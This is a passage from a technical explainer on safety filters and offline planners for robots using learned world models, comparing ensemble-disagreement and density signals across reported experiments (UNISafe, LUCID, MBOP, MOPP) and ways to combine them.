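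The threshold ε comes from recordings held out from training. In one experiment, Seo and colleagues found the 95th percentile of u within each of 100 held-out trajectories and set ε to the 96th smallest of these values. A new trajectory from the same source then has at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of its steps exceed ε. This limits false alarms on familiar data, but it doesn't show how many unfamiliar transitions the filter will catch, because the calibration set contains none.

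The reachability computation then looks ahead. Ignoring a discount factor, it solves

V(z,u) = min{ margin(z,u), max over a of V(z′,u′) }

V here is the worst margin on the safest available path, much as a Lyapunov density model tracks the lowest density on a path. If the gripper is in a state with a margin of 0.6, but every possible action leads to one of the two failures in the table, V is already −0.5, the value of the better failure. The filter therefore has to intervene before the gripper reaches that state. Reinforcement learning inside the world model approximates V and a fallback policy that always chooses the safest action. During operation, the filter allows an action if V at the predicted next state is above a small positive number, and otherwise executes the fallback. Seo and colleagues also describe a version that stops the robot if even the fallback action causes too much disagreement.

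### How well the filter worked

Seo and colleagues first tested different signals within the same filter, on a simulated car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. All 1,000 recorded drives had stayed out of the forbidden area, so the model had no data from inside it. The filter kept 96.7% of test drives safe with the divergence, 93.8% with the variance of the members' means, 79.0% with the largest predicted noise, 76.9% with a density over latent states and actions, and 64.0% with a density over latent states alone.

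They attribute the last result to the fact that world models can imagine familiar states in unfamiliar situations. The density over states and actions classified states as safe or unsafe about as accurately as the variance of the means did (92.9% and 93.0%), but it was much worse at keeping the car safe, a difference that classification accuracy alone would not have shown.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to remove the middle block from a stack of three. The world model was trained on 3,000 trajectories, including failures, and each filter guarded the same task policy in runs from 1,000 random starts.

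| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and density | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| Known failures and largest predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% |
| Known failures and variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Known failures and divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Seo and colleagues say their filter had the lowest failure rate, but the baseline that uses the variance of the means had slightly fewer failures. That baseline also left far more attempts unfinished, so the divergence offers the better balance. They call the baseline "TotalUncertainty", though it compares only the members' means and is a disagreement signal in the sense used here. Disagreement did better than density in both simulations, although Seo and colleagues tried only one kind of density model.

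Another test with the car varied the number of recorded failures by adding different numbers of random drives to 1,000 safe ones. A few of the random drives entered the forbidden area. With no random drives, a filter that covered only known failures classified states no better than chance, at 50%, while the full filter reached 84%. With 50 random drives the figures were 84% and 93%, and with 500 both were 97%. The disagreement term therefore helps most when recorded failures are rare.

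In a Jenga test on a real robot arm, Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 720 trajectories, 90 of which were failures. They then replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. It fell in 8% of the replays with the full filter and in 82% with a filter for known failures only. This is a large effect, but the blocks always started in nearly the same arrangement, and the hardware test didn't include a density signal.

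### Where the filter stays calm

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a simulated driving test in which this filter misses a hazard, the same problem as with the unseen wall. The car travels 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone, and none of the 1,500 training drives included that zone. Every network had learned the normal speed, so the divergence stayed low there and the car hit an obstacle.

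Their own filter compares each latent state the model predicts with the one it infers from the next camera image. The filter draws a ball around the next prediction, with a radius based on recent errors, and uses the lowest safety value inside it. If the predicted state has a value of 0.3 but the ball contains a state at −0.1, the filter intervenes. In the slippery zone, the errors rose at once and the car turned away in time. But the filter can react only after an error has occurred, so it can help when errors build up over several steps, but not when the first one results in a fall from a dock.

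A filter can also lack the information it needs. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent state, so the filter has to treat both alike. If the encoder maps a full cup and an empty cup to the same latent state, the filter must either forbid tilting both or allow tilting both and let the full one spill.

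UNISafe also doesn't guard against bad luck, because it judges safety by the expected outcome. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses this with LUCID, which plans for the worst plausible outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a robot slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate, and the egg may land properly or flip over depending on how much oil is underneath. LUCID searches for the most harmful next state close to the model's predicted distribution, excluding out-of-distribution latent states.

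The out-of-distribution test has opposite effects in the two methods. UNISafe counts an out-of-distribution state as a failure, which makes the robot more cautious, while LUCID treats it as something that would not really happen, which keeps the robot from becoming too cautious. On a real robot arm, LUCID's safety filter lowered the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

### MBOP and MOPP

Safety filters correct a controller from outside, but a planner can also build both signals into its own search, as two methods show. *Model-Based Offline Planning* (Argenson and Dulac-Arnold, 2020) introduced MBOP, which uses a behavior prior to suggest actions. *Model-Based Offline Planning with Trajectory Pruning* (Zhan, Zhu and Xu, 2021) extended it to MOPP, which allows bolder suggestions and then removes the doubtful ones.

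| Step | MBOP | MOPP |
|---|---|---|
| Propose an action | Take the prior's action and add a little noise | Sample several actions from a widened prior and keep the one with the highest estimated value |
| Imagine the result | Use the same ensemble member for the whole rollout | Pick a random member at each step |
| Score the rollout | Add up the members' average predicted rewards and an estimate of later reward | The same |
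| Discard | Nothing | Rollouts in which any step's largest pairwise difference reaches a threshold |
| Choose | Average the actions of all rollouts, giving more weight to higher returns | The same, with the remaining rollouts |

MBOP's caution comes only from the prior. It has an ensemble but doesn't use disagreement as a caution signal, so three members that predict rewards of 8, 10 and 12 count the same as three that all predict 10.

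MOPP's veto has an exception. If fewer than 20% of the rollouts survive, the planner restores the rejected ones with the lowest total disagreement until it reaches 20%. With 100 rollouts and 12 survivors, for example, it restores eight. This ensures that the planner has something to choose from, but it weakens the veto when most plans look doubtful.

The final averaging can also turn plans that passed the check into an unsafe one. In the earlier post example, averaging plans that go left of the post with equally good plans that go right gives a plan that hits it. Neither planner tests the averaged action before executing it.

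The table below gives normalized D4RL scores from Zhan and colleagues, averaged over three simulated robots. It includes MOPO, which penalizes predicted noise and has no behavior prior.

| Source of the recordings | MBOP | MOPP | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 8.4 | 9.8 | 20.2 |
| Partly trained policy | 44.8 | 52.4 | 29.4 |
| Recordings made while training a policy | 21.5 | 31.3 | 53.2 |
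| Partly trained policy and expert | 77.1 | 98.2 | 43.9 |

MOPP did better than MBOP on 10 of the 12 datasets. Both did better than MOPO on recordings of competent policies and worse on random or varied recordings. A prior helps only if the recorded actions are worth imitating. When they are, a small dataset can be enough. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold report near-optimal control of a simulated cart-pole and a four-legged robot from as few as 5,000 recorded steps.

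Unlike MBOP, MOPP also uses autoregressive networks and picks high-value actions, so its advantage doesn't come from the veto alone. Zhan and colleagues separated some of these effects on a two-legged walker. Widening the prior moderately helped, and at that width the planner did better with the veto than without it. At twice that width the score fell sharply, because most rollouts were bad and the planner had to reuse ones it had rejected. A threshold of 2 gave better results than 0.1 or 10.

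Newer systems still separate proposing actions from checking them. In another application of LUCID, a policy trained to generate robot movements proposes several candidates, and the world model evaluates each one by its worst plausible outcome. Seo and Bajcsy report that this raised the success rate on a real robot arm from 35% to 70%. Unlike MOPP's veto, which can only detect disagreement, this check also looks for bad outcomes.

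### Three ways to combine the signals

The simplest combination subtracts both signals from the reward. This requires a common scale for quantities as different as a log density and a distance in meters. Such a scale can be fragile, as shown by the equal-weight score that failed to transfer between world models. A high enough predicted reward can also outweigh any penalty. For example, a sound plan with a predicted reward of 100 and penalties of 4 scores 96. A plan with penalties of 30 and a predicted reward that is 150 only because the model is wrong scores 120, so the planner picks it instead.

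A designer can instead require a plan to pass both the density check and the disagreement check. If each check independently misses 10% of bad plans, only 1% will pass both. But if each also independently rejects 20% of good plans, 36% will fail at least one. The checks will stop fewer bad plans if they tend to miss the same ones.

The third option follows MOPP. The planner samples actions from a behavior prior and rejects those on which the models disagree too much. This is less strict about rare actions than a threshold on the prior. For example, hard braking has a prior of 1% on the open highway, so a planner that draws 100 actions there will include it at least once in 63% of its decisions, and can then use the models to evaluate it. But the prior doesn't account for how rare a state is, so the planner has to rely on disagreement alone for caution about rare states.

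The table shows how these rules apply to the four cells of the earlier table of common and rare inputs. For the second rule, "rare" refers to the state and action together.

| | Sum of penalties | Both must approve | Prior proposes, disagreement vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, well predicted | Allows it | Allows it | Allows it |
| Rare, well predicted | Charges for rarity | Rejects it needlessly | Allows it if the prior proposes it |
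| Rare, badly predicted | Charges for it, but reward can outweigh the charge | Rejects it, even if the models share the mistake | Rejects it only if the models disagree |
| Common, badly predicted | Usually allows it | Usually allows it | Usually allows it |

Only the second rule reliably stops the robot before the unseen wall, but it also stops the robot in the open corridor. The third rule suits tasks where mistakes do little harm and the recordings come from competent behavior. None of the rules handles the case in the bottom row, which requires a better model or a planner that considers the full range of outcomes.

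The staircase belongs in the top row because it is common and the model predicts it well, so all three rules let the robot fall. To prevent that, the designer can add a failure classifier or a cost limit as a separate veto that no amount of predicted reward can outweigh.
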